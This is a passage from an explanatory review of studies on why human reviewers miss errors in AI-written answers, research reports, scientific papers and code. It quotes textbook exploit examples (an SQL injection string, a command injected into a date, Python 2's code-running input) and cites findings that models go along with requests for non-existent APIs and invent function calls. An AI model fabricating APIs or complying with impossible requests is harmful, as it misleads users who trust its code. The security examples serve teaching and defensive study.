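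The researchers also had GPT-5 look for errors. They then took 834 sections, mainly ones where the annotators disagreed with one another or with GPT-5, and had general practitioners and professional fact-checkers separately decide whether each contained an error. An individual annotator had flagged only about a fifth of the errors identified by the general practitioners, and about a fifth of those identified by the fact-checkers.

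| First-stage annotators | Had to find a source? | Errors flagged, by the general practitioners' decisions | Errors flagged, by the fact-checkers' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Yes | 37% | 35% |
| Students | Yes | 22% | 23% |
| Medical experts | No | 12% | 11% |

The study was not designed to compare these groups. The researchers did not assign sections to the groups at random, so the medical experts may have seen harder ones. Cecil and Freedman suggest that the experts may also have relied more on what they already knew, because they were allowed to skip searching for a source. If so, experts who were sure of a false statement would have made knowledge misses, and those who skimmed familiar material would have made inspection misses.

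The second-stage results suggest that a difference in attention explains many of the misses better than a difference in medical knowledge. The general practitioners, instructed to answer from what they already knew, initially found an error in 65% of the sections and said they would need to do research in only 12%. Many of the overlooked errors were therefore ones that a doctor could recognise without looking anything up. The general practitioners saw a short excerpt and knew that an earlier reviewer had found a problem in it. The first-stage experts had to work through the whole answer, under guidelines stating that many, if not most, sections would be accurate.

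The comparison has weaknesses. The general practitioners were different people from the first-stage experts, and they could change their initial judgement after reading the earlier reviewers' comments. The warning may also have made them too ready to see errors. In the 114 cases where two of them judged the same section, both found an error in 90, neither found one in 2, and they disagreed in 22.

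The two stages also used different standards. Under their guidelines, first-stage annotators did not have to verify references, while the general practitioners were told that an incorrect or non-existent publication could count as a minor error. Citation problems came up in the comments on 21% of the sections that the general practitioners judged to be wrong. First-stage annotators who left a reference unchecked were following instructions, so counting that as a miss makes them look worse than they were. Cecil and Freedman add that their method can't separate simple mistakes, such as those due to fatigue, from real disagreement.

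They repeated the procedure on MedExpert, a set of medical answers that other researchers had already annotated. GPT-5 flagged errors in 65 sections that the original annotators had passed, and general practitioners confirmed 78% of them. Some of these errors were outside the original project's intended scope, such as how an answer categorised a type of cheese.

First-stage annotators also rated each answer's overall accuracy before going through its sections. When every section of a one- or two-section answer turned out to contain an error, they had most often rated the answer fully accurate. The contractors who called faulty ChatGPT answers "flawless" had also judged each answer as a whole. A single overall rating is therefore weak evidence of whether the rater checked individual claims.

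### Specialists and research reports

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) found that specialists made many errors even when checking material from their own fields. The specialists were PhD students in fields such as control theory, public health and education. Each wrote six research questions in an area where they had at least one first-author publication. AI research systems produced long reports in response, and the specialists chose the three they felt most confident about checking.

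The specialists judged about 40 claims from each report. A quarter of the claims they saw were hidden tests with known answers, and their full pay depended on passing. For most of these tests, the researchers had altered a sentence from a report to make it false. Some alterations involved the sources, such as inventing a reference or crediting a finding to the wrong paper. Others involved the reasoning, such as reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification so that a narrow result became a general one. The remaining tests were true, narrow claims that their sources supported.

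Without AI help, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 were false, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists got about 56 wrong. Even if those included all 23 true claims, they accepted at least 33 false ones, or 28%. If they got every true claim right, they accepted 47% of the false ones. (This assumes that the scoring only distinguished supported claims from unsupported ones.)

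Huang and colleagues then showed the specialists an AI system's verdicts and reasons, warned them that these could be wrong, and let them revise their own verdicts. After three rounds with progressively better systems, accuracy reached 90.9%. In the first round, the specialist was wrong and the AI was right on 28% of the hidden claims, and the specialists accepted four out of five of these corrections. They also rejected most of the AI's mistakes on claims they had judged correctly, so they were not simply deferring to it.

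The specialists could therefore recognise a good argument about most of the claims once they saw one, so the subject matter was probably not beyond them. We still can't tell what they had lacked, because the AI's reasons, like any critique, could help at several steps at once. The specialists also saw the same claims in every round, and some of the improvement may have come from looking again.

A pilot study led the researchers to suspect that annotators miss errors because of limits in both knowledge and attention. They noticed that annotators became slower and less reliable when a report strayed even slightly from their specialty, which suggests knowledge misses. For example, an expert in training language models with reinforcement learning struggled with a report on systems that retrieve documents before answering. Annotators also did well on the first few claims and worse as the session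 went on, which could come from skipping material or losing track of it. These are the researchers' observations, and they give no figures for how many errors either problem caused.

### Proofs and scientific papers

Much of the evidence of an error in a long argument is in the argument itself, so the rater has to follow the reasoning as well as check the facts. Suppose a mathematical proof assumes on page 2 that a number is even, then on page 9 applies the result to every whole number. Each page looks correct on its own, so a rater who forgets the condition will make a tracing miss. Knowledge also matters when a proof relies on a published theorem, because the rater has to know when that theorem holds.

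*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers of scientific papers missed major errors and recommended the flawed papers for publication. It also cites evidence that people who judge several qualities at once judge each of them less well. A reviewer who is thinking about novelty, clarity and importance may never look for errors, which would lead to inspection misses.

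Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The human reviews were the official ones published by the journals, and the AI reviews came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Each model could open the manuscript, supplementary files and submitted code, and make up to five criticisms per paper. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms, without treating either kind of reviewer as the standard. They decided whether each criticism was correct and, if so, how significant it was and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

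About 26% of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review, and the scientists judged 81.8% of these to be correct. Roughly one in five AI criticisms was therefore both correct and new (0.26 × 0.818 ≈ 0.21). About one in eight was also highly significant and well supported. The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewers, whose criticisms were correct 92.3% of the time.

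Human reviewers also overlooked, or left out, much of what other reviewers raised. Only 25.8% of one reviewer's criticisms matched one in another reviewer's report on the same paper. Some of this variation is useful, because reviewers with different expertise notice different things.

These figures can't be read as miss rates. Many criticisms ask for an extra comparison or a clearer explanation and don't identify an error. A human reviewer may also have noticed a problem and thought it too small to mention, which would be a reporting miss. The AI criticisms that no human reviewer made were less often highly significant than those a human also made, as one would expect if reviewers had left out some minor points on purpose.

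The scientists' written comments come closer to explaining why human reviewers miss things. Kim and colleagues sorted 132 comments on the strengths of the AI reviews. Scientists praised the reviews' attention to statistics and methods in 45 comments, the largest group. They praised inspection of the submitted code in 28, technical depth in a specialised field in 27, and the detection of inconsistencies between sections of a paper in 15. These figures count what the scientists chose to praise, so they can't be read as counts of inspection, knowledge and tracing misses by the human reviewers. For example, if an AI found a problem by opening the code, people may have missed it for some reason other than not opening the code.

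One comment does give a reason. GPT-5.2 had criticized a physics paper that used neural networks to describe electrons. It compared a formula in the text with the algorithm and source code, and pointed out that readers could not tell which of two versions of the method the researchers had used. The scientist assessing this criticism was impressed, and added that they did not regularly check code themselves because it would take a lot of time.

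Kim and colleagues take the comment as evidence that human reviewers typically skip this check. That is plausible, because 74% of the papers came with code and the median paper had 18 code files. But the scientist was describing a personal habit, and the researchers did not record which files the journals' reviewers opened. Even a reviewer who opened the code in this case would have had to compare it with the formula and the algorithm to see the problem.

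## When did the reviewer simply not look for the error?

To find inspection misses, researchers can change what reviewers pay attention to without teaching them anything about the error. In one design, they let reviewers finish, warn them that the code contains a certain kind of problem, and see who finds it on a second look.

### A warning and a second look

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, ran such an experiment online with 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each participant reviewed about 140 lines of new Java code for managing employees' holidays. The code contained one of two security flaws, which the researchers assigned at random. They told participants that they wanted to improve code review and did not mention security.

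Eighty participants received code with an SQL injection flaw. SQL is a language for querying databases, and the flawed function builds its query by joining pieces of text:

```
"SELECT * FROM tblemployees WHERE employeeID='" + employeeID + "'"
```

If `employeeID` is 1042, the query returns the employee with that number. But if a user enters `' or '1'='1`, the query returns every employee, because the condition becomes "the number is blank or 1 equals 1", which is always true.

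The other 66 participants received a function that calculates the price of extra holiday days. It multiplies the number of days by a rate that depends on seniority, then by 10, and nothing stops a user from entering a negative number. At a rate of 2, five extra days cost 5 × 2 × 10 = 100, but minus five days cost −100, so the company pays the employee.

The SQL injection and negative quantity flaws both occur because the program doesn't check what the user enters, and participants could see all the code they needed to find either one. The main difference is that SQL injection has a pattern familiar from textbooks, while the negative quantity flaw has no famous example.

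After the first review, participants answered questions about their security knowledge and habits. The researchers then told them that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind or where, and asked them to review the code again unless they thought they had already found it.

| | SQL injection | Negative quantity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 66 | 146 |
| Found the flaw in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) | 66 (45%) |
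| Found it only after the warning | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Never found it | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Share of first-review misses recovered | 46% | 13% | 25% |

The paper's text gives 18% for the first review of the negative quantity, but the counts in its table come to 21%. The paper also describes SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found, but that is an odds ratio, and the percentages differ by a factor of about three.

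After the warning, participants found the flaw in 20 of the 80 cases where they had missed it, or a quarter. Nearly half of those who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only about one in eight of those who had missed the negative quantity did.

### Reading the second result

Lack of knowledge probably did not cause the 20 recovered misses. The warning contained no facts about databases or holiday prices, so participants who found the flaw after reading it must have already known enough to recognise it, unless they looked something up in between.

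Most of the 20 were probably inspection misses. When the researchers asked participants why they had found the SQL injection only on the second attempt, participants mentioned needing a reminder to focus on security in 13 answers. One participant had at first been "looking mainly for good programming practices". In three answers, participants said they had noticed the flaw the first time but were not confident that it was a real problem, so those were reporting misses.

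A second look also gives reviewers more time, and someone who lost track of the code on the first reading might follow it on the second. The experiment had no group that looked again without being warned, so it can't separate the effect of the extra time from that of the warning. However, Braz and colleagues had also inserted an ordinary functional bug, a mishandled boundary case, which 76 participants found in the first review. None of the other 70 reported it in the second. Rereading alone seems to have done little, although by then participants were looking for a security flaw, and some may have skipped the second review.

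The 60 participants who never found the flaw are harder to classify. Those who missed the SQL injection most often cited a lack of knowledge or experience (seven mentions). One wrote, "I didn't know that this was a vulnerability." Those who missed the negative quantity most often cited a lack of attention (ten mentions) or a focus on other aspects of the code (nine), while lack of knowledge had six mentions. In another eight mentions, participants said they had mistaken the boundary-case bug for the vulnerability. Some of them may never have looked again, because the instructions let anyone who thought they had found the flaw skip the second review.

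It is also hard to say what knowledge the others lacked, since any developer knows that a number can be negative. The warning didn't specify a type of vulnerability, so many participants may have looked for well-known attacks. A reviewer who did that without considering the range of a number still didn't look for the right kind of problem, so missing the error after a general warning doesn't prove that the reviewer lacked knowledge.

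Knowing to ask "what if this is negative?" may itself be security knowledge. Braz and colleagues suggest something similar when they say that mistaking an ordinary bug for a vulnerability may also reflect a lack of security knowledge. The experiment can't show whether this is right. A more specific warning, such as "check what users can enter", would help, because a participant who still failed would be much more likely to have a gap in knowledge or reasoning.

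### Asking for security from the start

In a second experiment, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (*Less is More*, 2022) had 150 participants each review 160 lines of Java code only once. The code registered users for a web service and had two security flaws. When a database error occurred, it wrote the failed query to a log file, along with the user's private details. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

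The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One received no special instructions, and the other three were asked to focus on security. Of those three, one also received a checklist of 22 questions, some of them irrelevant to the code, and another received a checklist of seven questions, all relevant. Both checklists included items related to the two flaws.

| Group | Participants | Found the logging flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
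|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and long checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and short checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The paper gives the last figure as 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%. Its headline result, that instructed reviewers were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, is again an odds ratio.

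Participants were assigned to groups at random, so about the same share of each group should have known that MD5 is weak. Comparing the groups' miss rates therefore gives an estimate of how many misses came from not looking for security problems. The instruction alone reduced the share of participants who missed the MD5 flaw from 79% to 39%, which means it prevented about half of the misses (40 ÷ 79). For the logging flaw, the miss rate fell from 97% to 54%, a little under half. These estimates are rough because the groups were small.

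The remaining misses seem to have had different causes for the two flaws. Participants who missed MD5 despite the instruction mostly said they lacked knowledge or experience (seven mentions). For the logging flaw, more said they had overlooked it (six) than said they lacked knowledge (four). This makes sense, because spotting the MD5 flaw requires knowing that MD5 is weak, while the logging flaw is easy to understand once the reviewer notices what the program writes to the log.

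Neither checklist significantly improved results over the instruction alone. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, and a few participants ignored the checklist or read it only after their review. Some participants said the checklist had made them go back and check the logging code. But a checklist can't help much if the reviewer doesn't know the answer to its question. One participant who had a checklist and missed the MD5 flaw wrote that they had considered MD5 a good choice. Everyone with a checklist also received the instruction, so we don't know how well a checklist would work for reviewers who hadn't been asked to think about security.

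Directing reviewers towards one kind of problem might make them overlook others. *Less is More* can't test this, because its code had no other planted bugs. *First Come First Served* describes an experiment by Spadini and colleagues that tested it by showing participants an existing review comment about one bug. The comment did not make participants overlook other kinds of bug, and it reminded them of a kind they did not usually look for.

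A prompt may help even when it doesn't mention a type of bug. In *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness* (Yu, Cogo and colleagues, 2024), 48 people reviewed Java changes. About half of them saw risk scores based on the history of each change's author, files and methods, such as how many bugs a file had contained before. The scores contained no information about the bugs in the change itself, but the reviewers who saw them found a larger share of the known bugs. They were not significantly faster. The researchers had aimed for 106 participants, so this evidence is weaker than the results on security instructions.

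### Why reviewers leave security out

That one instruction can make so much difference suggests that many reviewers don't look for security problems by default. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) asked 182 code reviewers, most of them developers, what kinds of issue they focus on. Only nine mentioned security, while 23 mentioned performance. When later asked directly about security, 111 said they always consider it.

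The researchers also interviewed ten developers, seven of whom assumed that another team or another part of the software handled security. One front-end developer, who builds the part of an application that users see, thought security was more a matter for the back end, which handles the data. A back-end developer said they could not easily check for front-end vulnerabilities. If each expects the other to check, two competent reviewers can miss a flaw because neither looked for it.

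Asked what makes security difficult in code review, survey respondents most often named insufficient knowledge and training (44 mentions). Only eight mentioned a lack of security awareness during reviews. Developers put more weight on knowledge than the two experiments suggest, perhaps because people find it hard to notice what they were not looking for.

Records from a real project show a similar weakness. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) compared 516 reviews from Google's Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with 374 that let one through. Eighty-one of the defects involved a failure to check input properly, the broad category that includes both flaws in the 2021 experiment, and reviewers missed 72 of them. This isn't a miss rate, because the researchers collected the two sets of reviews differently. They also think such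 defects may be hard to spot without running the code, so inattention may not explain every miss.

Attention is a more likely explanation for another result from Chromium OS. When a change was labelled as a bug fix, the odds that reviewers had caught its security defect were about 4.5 times as high. Paul and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers are more careful with bug fixes. They were surprised to find that people who had done more reviews were less likely to catch a defect. They suggest that frequent reviewers may be tired or rushed, or that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach security skills. The first two explanations concern attention and the third concerns knowledge, but the project's records aren't enough to tell which is right.

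### Files at the end of the list

Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and many reviewers start at the top. *First Come First Served* looked at comments on 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files nearer the end of the list received fewer comments. This held after the researchers controlled for the size of the changes, the number of commenters, and whether a file contained tests. Later files might still have had fewer problems, so the researchers also ran an experiment that varied where the same bugs appeared in the list.

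The 106 participants reviewed five files of similar length. The first and last files each contained one bug, and the researchers swapped these two files for about half of the participants. One bug was in a function that sets customer discounts. According to its documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get 10% off, but the code tests whether the level is greater than 2, so customers at level 2 get no discount. The other bug was a missing `break`, the Java command that ends one branch of a multi-way choice. Without it, the program calculates the UK shipping cost, then continues into the next branch and doubles it.

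Participants found the discount bug in 34 of 56 reviews (61%) when its file came first and in 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. They found the missing `break` in 26 of 50 reviews (52%) when its file came first and in 24 of 56 (43%) when it came last, a difference that could easily be chance.

The researchers suggest that the discount bug takes more mental effort to find than the missing `break`. A reviewer has to read the documentation, remember the rule and compare it with the code, while an experienced developer can recognise a missing `break` as a pattern. One participant who missed the discount bug admitted not reading the documentation carefully enough, which suggests skimming in at least that case. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, though they may not have been looking at the files the whole time.

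After the researchers revealed the bugs, 77 of the 106 participants said the file's position had not influenced whether they found the discount bug. Many were probably right about their own review, because position changes the result for only some people. But reviewers can't know what they would have found with the files in a different order. Similarly, a participant in the two security experiments who blamed a lack of knowledge may be right, but they don't know what they would have noticed with a different instruction.

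### Does spending longer help?

OpenAI's researchers ranked shorter reviews (fewer words, not less time) first among the causes of the contractors' misses. Studies that timed reviewers found only a weak connection between time and success.

In the 2021 security experiment, review time did not significantly predict whether participants found the flaw, either before or after the warning. In *Less is More*, participants who took longer were more likely to find the logging flaw, but not significantly more likely to find the MD5 flaw. The effect of the security instruction remained after the researchers allowed for review time, so longer reviews alone can't explain it. In *First Come First Served*, total review time did not predict whether participants found either bug.

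These comparisons share a weakness, because nobody assigned participants to spend more or less time. A skilled reviewer may finish quickly and a confused one slowly, and reviewers who find a bug need extra time to describe it. The researchers also removed people who barely tried. The 2021 experiment excluded anyone who skipped or skimmed the first review, and *First Come First Served* excluded people who spent under ten minutes and left no comments. These exclusions make the results more reliable for people who make an effort, but leave out some of the careless reviewing that probably causes many inspection misses at work.

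In project records, the time between the start and end of a review is an even weaker measure of effort. Paul and colleagues found that reviewers of Chromium OS were more likely to catch a security defect when the review took longer, but their measure includes the hours when nobody was looking at the code. According to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021), reviews finish sooner when the change is small and when few other changes are waiting, neither of which shows how carefully anyone read the code.

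Automated help does not necessarily change how long people spend reviewing code. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) compared reviewers who worked alone with reviewers who started from an existing review, in some cases an automated one. It found no significant difference in total time, time spent on the code, or time spent on comments.

Eye tracking measures attention more directly than review time does. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, had 32 software practitioners review four Python files, parts of which were labelled as AI-generated. People had written all the code, and the same passages appeared with the label for some participants and without it for others, so any difference came from what the participants believed about the code.

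Participants spent longer looking at labelled code, by about 15 seconds, or 60%, for one 25-line passage, though the label made almost no difference for very short passages. But the label did not change how far participants' eyes jumped as they read. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants spent more time on the labelled code without reading it more thoroughly. Many participants nevertheless said they had been more thorough. The researchers did not measure how many bugs participants found, so we don't know whether the extra time helped.

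The label also changed what some participants looked for. Twelve of the 32 said they had judged labelled code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI less concentrated on whether the logic was correct, while those who trusted it more expected fewer logical errors and checked readability and style instead. One test manager trusted the logic of AI-generated code more than that of human code, and reported paying it little attention unless there was time to spare. A reviewer who expects fewer logical errors could look straight at a faulty line and still miss the error, much as the radiologists missed the gorilla.

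## When is unfamiliarity with an API the cause?

Reviewers can miss an error in how code uses an API because they see only the call. The implementation is inside the library, so they have to assume what the function does, often from its name. If that assumption is wrong, the line can look correct and run without raising an error, but do something other than what they expect.

An API blindspot is a function whose real behaviour differs from what a developer assumes, so that insecure use looks correct. One example is the C function `strcpy`, which copies text without checking that it fits in the space provided. A developer quoted in *API Blindspots* (Oliveira, Lin and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that "it's not called unsafe_strcpy() or anything".

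### A file search that runs commands

Brun, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code*, gave developers short programs to interpret, including this one:

```
import os
print "For which pathname do you want to search?"
path = input('> ')
if os.path.exists(str(path)):
    print path, "pathname exists."
else:
    print path, "pathname does not exist."
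```

The program asks for the location of a file and reports whether the file exists. Participants had to choose what would happen if the user typed `os.system("date")`. The options included displaying the current date, printing "pathname does not exist.", and crashing.

1. The first line loads `os`, a library that includes a function for running system commands.
2. The second line has `print` without parentheses, which works only in Python 2, an old version of the language.
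3. In Python 2, `input` treats whatever the user types as Python code and runs it. The computer therefore runs the `date` command and displays the date. The command returns 0 to show that it succeeded, so `path` now holds the number 0.
4. The fourth line checks whether there is a file named "0".
5. Unless there is one, the program prints "0 pathname does not exist."

The correct answer is that the program displays the date. An attacker could type a command that deletes files instead.

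In Python 3, `input` returns the text the user typed, and the same line is harmless. A developer who knows only that version would expect the program to look for a file with an odd name and not find it. The missing parentheses are the only clue that this expectation is wrong. Brun and colleagues did not check whether participants knew Python 3 better than Python 2, although they think this was unlikely to matter. No other puzzle depended on the version.

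Even in this puzzle, a developer who knows how the old `input` works still has to notice the parentheses and connect the two. The wrong answer is also partly true, since the program does usually print "pathname does not exist." after the date. A few participants may therefore have understood the code and still been marked wrong.

### Three linked experiments

Oliveira and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind in Java, and Brun and colleagues repeated it in Python with new puzzles. Ivory, Towse and colleagues then gave eight of the Python puzzles to 37 freelancers (*Software Vulnerabilities as Cognitive Blindspots*, 2026). They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

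In all three experiments, participants described what each program did and then answered a multiple-choice question about it. The researchers did not tell them the study was about security. In the Python replication, participants could use outside resources, but none reported running the code.

| Study | Language | Participants | Puzzles each, with and without a blindspot | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
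| Oliveira and colleagues | Java | 109 | 4 and 2 | 0.44 |
| Brun and colleagues | Python | 129 | 4 and 2 | 0.17 |
| Ivory and colleagues | Python | 37 | 6 and 2 | 0.28 |

The Java developers solved 46% of the puzzles without a blindspot and 29% of those with one. The Python developers in the second study solved 74% and 36%.

In the 2026 study, a blindspot multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.28 (the odds ratio). The odds are the chance of getting the answer right divided by the chance of getting it wrong, so a 74% success rate means odds of 74 ÷ 26, or about 2.85. Multiplying that by 0.28 gives odds of about 0.80, which is a success rate of 44% (0.80 ÷ 1.80).

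Ivory and colleagues misread their own figure when they write that, on a puzzle with a blindspot, a wrong answer is 3.53 times as likely as a right one. The 3.53 is the inverse of their odds ratio of 0.28, and it compares the odds of a wrong answer on puzzles with a blindspot to the odds on puzzles without one. In the example above, a wrong answer would be only about 1.3 times as likely as a right one. They also describe their effect as larger than the one Brun and colleagues found, but by this measure it was smaller, because 0.28 is closer to 1 than Brun and colleagues' 0.17.

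Some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty between the puzzles. In the Java study, the multiple-choice question was about security in the blindspot puzzles and about ordinary behaviour in the others, and one kind may have been harder. The 2026 study had only two puzzles without a blindspot, one of them five lines long. If those two were unusually easy, the blindspots would look more harmful than they were.

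### Not every blindspot is a missing fact

Some of the Java puzzles depended on obscure facts about the API. The function `getSize`, which reports the size of a file in a zip archive, returns −1 when the size is unknown. `deleteOnExit` deletes a temporary file only if the program shuts down normally, so a crash can leave private data on the disk. A reviewer who doesn't know these facts can't work them out from the call.

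Six of the 16 Java blindspot puzzles were instead about failing to check user input. In one, a method called `setDate` adds the text it receives to a Windows command and runs the result. If the text is `10-12-2015 && shutdown /s`, the computer changes the date and then shuts down. A developer may know how to run a command from Java and still make an inspection miss by not thinking of a malicious date, much as the reviewers of the holiday code didn't think of a negative number of days.

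Oliveira and colleagues found that developers who scored higher on openness, a personality trait linked to curiosity and imagination, solved more blindspot puzzles. They suggest that these developers were better at thinking of unexpected inputs. Brun and colleagues did not find the same effect in Python.

Missing checks made up an even larger share of the blindspots in the 2026 study. Ivory and colleagues label only one of their six blindspots "Function Misuse". Four involve missing validation or verification, and the other lets a file change between when a program checks it and when it uses it. The odds ratio of 0.28 therefore doesn't measure the effect of missing API knowledge alone.

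### Why didn't experience help?

More experienced developers did no better on the blindspot puzzles in any of the three studies. In the 2026 study, neither security knowledge nor security experience predicted success. Working memory did not predict success in the Java study, nor did scores on a memory span test in the Python replication.

These results are less surprising if API knowledge consists of many separate facts. Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* that languages like Python have over 590,000 external libraries. Someone can write Java for ten years without ever reading a file's size from a zip archive. Years of practice make a developer more likely to know any given fact, but perhaps only slightly more likely to know an obscure one.

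The choice of puzzles also made experience less likely to help. The researchers took functions that often appear in vulnerability databases or that developers often discuss in forums, so working programmers were already known to make these mistakes. Experience may help more with ordinary API errors. The studies also included few beginners. About 97% of the participants in the Python replication had used the language for at least two years, and Ivory and colleagues turned away 89 of 126 applicants, some for lack of relevant experience.

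#### Familiar functions with unfamiliar behaviour

Participants did not find the blindspot functions unfamiliar. In the Java study, they rated their familiarity with the functions in each puzzle from 1 to 10, and the average was only 0.1 points lower for puzzles with a blindspot. The Python replication found no significant difference either.

These ratings don't show that participants knew the relevant facts. A developer who has often used `input` in Python 3 will rate it as familiar but may be wrong about how it behaves in Python 2. Such a developer has no reason to open the manual, as they would for an unfamiliar name. This may be why access to outside resources did not close the gap.

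Brun and colleagues conclude that familiarity had no effect on whether developers solved the puzzles, but they compared average familiarity ratings between the two kinds of puzzle, not success rates between people who gave high and low ratings. Ivory and colleagues did test whether familiarity ratings predicted success, and found no significant effect. In a separate analysis, each extra point of confidence on a ten-point scale multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.23, so some participants may have had a sense of when they were unsure.

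#### Known but not recalled

Developers may also know a fact but fail to think of it while reading code. Ivory and colleagues favour this explanation. They draw on dual processing theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive judgement from slower, deliberate reasoning. They argue that a developer relying on intuition can overlook a vulnerability they know about "in principle".

Ivory and colleagues' main test of this idea went wrong. They used two versions of the cognitive reflection test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. On the original three-question version, none of the freelancers scored zero and 78% got everything right, compared with 17% in the 2005 study that introduced it. The researchers suspect that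 some participants used AI. The instructions had not forbidden it, and ChatGPT solved six of the seven questions in the two versions when the researchers tried it. The scores may therefore be a poor measure of how the participants themselves think.

In the Python replication, participants who remembered more words from a list after a delay also solved more blindspot puzzles. Brun and colleagues suggest that these participants were better at recalling past experience with the functions, but people with good long-term memories may also have learned more facts in the first place. The result could also be due to chance. The researchers tested seven cognitive measures. If none had a real effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 30% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95⁷).

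Brun and colleagues also speculate that Python developers take less care with simple code, since they found that blindspots were most harmful in the simplest Python programs. In Java, however, blindspots were most harmful in the most complex programs. Only three of the 22 Python puzzles were highly complex, so the contrast may depend on a few puzzles.

#### Too few participants

The studies may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit from experience or memory. In the Java study, each extra point on the working memory test was associated with 12% higher odds of success, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 3% lower to 28% higher. Only 90 developers had usable scores. The puzzles also fitted on one screen and put little load on working memory, so the result is weak evidence about longer code.

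The two Python studies used Bayes factors to distinguish "no effect" from "not enough data". A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit the hypothesis that there is an effect with how well they fit the hypothesis that there is none. Both teams treated values below 0.33 as support for no effect and values between 0.33 and 1 as inconclusive. The Bayes factor for experience was below 0.0001 in the replication and 0.09 in the 2026 study. The Bayes factor for security knowledge and experience was below 0.01 in the 2026 study.

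However, Ivory and colleagues' power analysis suggests that 37 people were far too few to detect these effects reliably. They estimate that, for an 80% chance of detecting each effect, a future study would need 144 participants for programming experience, 203 for technical proficiency and about 1,500 for security experience.

But the estimates came from the same 37 people. The researchers generated 740 artificial observations by adding random noise to the participants' characteristics and leaving their puzzle scores unchanged, so any coincidence among the 37 could look like a real effect in the larger set. In the simulation, for example, experience slightly raised scores while technical proficiency slightly lowered them. The analysis can help with planning a larger study, but it isn't new evidence that experience matters.

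These results don't show whether participants lacked the fact or failed to recall it, because no study tested separately whether each person knew it. Brun and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't show why blindspots cause mistakes. They add that some developers may have known about the unexpected behaviour but found that it made the code harder to follow, in which case their mistakes would be tracing misses. For functions such as `getSize`, a missing fact still seems the simplest explanation, since nothing in the code reveals the −1.

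### How often does AI-written code get an API wrong?

Recent measurements mostly count calls to things that don't exist, which are easier to identify than misuses of real functions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models 200 coding questions with two follow-ups each, for 600 responses per model. It counted a response as faulty if it contained an invented package, import, function or argument. Without web search, the rate was 25.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 32.2% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned on. Web search cut GPT-5.2's rate to 15.8%, but Opus 4.5's rate with search was 29.0%.

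Newer models have since overtaken both of these, and the questions were deliberately hard. One asked for five Scala libraries that implement a particular method of keeping a cluster of computers in sync. Everyday code probably contains fewer inventions. Another model, GPT-5-mini, checked the answers, so some verdicts may be wrong.

Invented function calls were more common than invented imports or installation commands. Fan and colleagues suggest that function names appear all over the web, while details of how the functions behave are mostly in the full documentation. Human reviewers may have a similar gap in their knowledge, since they see a function's name every time someone uses it but may never read its manual page.

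*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) measured how models respond when a user asks for something that doesn't exist. The 17 models tested went along with requests for non-existent Java APIs 33% of the time, and the largest models did so 15% of the time. These figures don't measure how often models invent API calls in ordinary work.

*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) used more typical programming tasks but older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. It reports non-existent library features in 8.1% to 40% of responses, depending on the model and the set of tasks. The study identified these features by four kinds of Python error that stop a program, so its count leaves out API mistakes that raise no error. The count also includes some failures that were not the model's fault, such as those caused by unclear instructions,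 which made up about a third of the cases examined by hand in two of the three sets of tasks.

### Which mistakes fail visibly?

Zhuo and colleagues sorted thousands of API mistakes by older coding models into four types: invented calls, real calls that don't suit the task, missing items and redundant calls. They automatically measured whether the model chose the same call as a human programmer. A different call can also be correct, so the study does not give a clean overall rate of misuse.

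The types differ in how easily a developer would notice them:

| Mistake | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Invented function | `pandas.read_jsonl("data.jsonl")` | Python stops with an error when it reaches the line |
| Invented argument | `json.loads(s, ignore_comments=True)` | Python stops with an error when it reaches the line |
| Missing required argument | A Java call that leaves out one of two required values | The compiler normally rejects the program |
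| Real function, wrong purpose | `np.abs` used to find the length of a vector | The call runs but returns the wrong thing |
| Real function, unexpected behaviour | `input` in Python 2 | The program works until someone types code |
| Redundant call | `initialize()` after a function that already initializes | The program runs, often with no effect |

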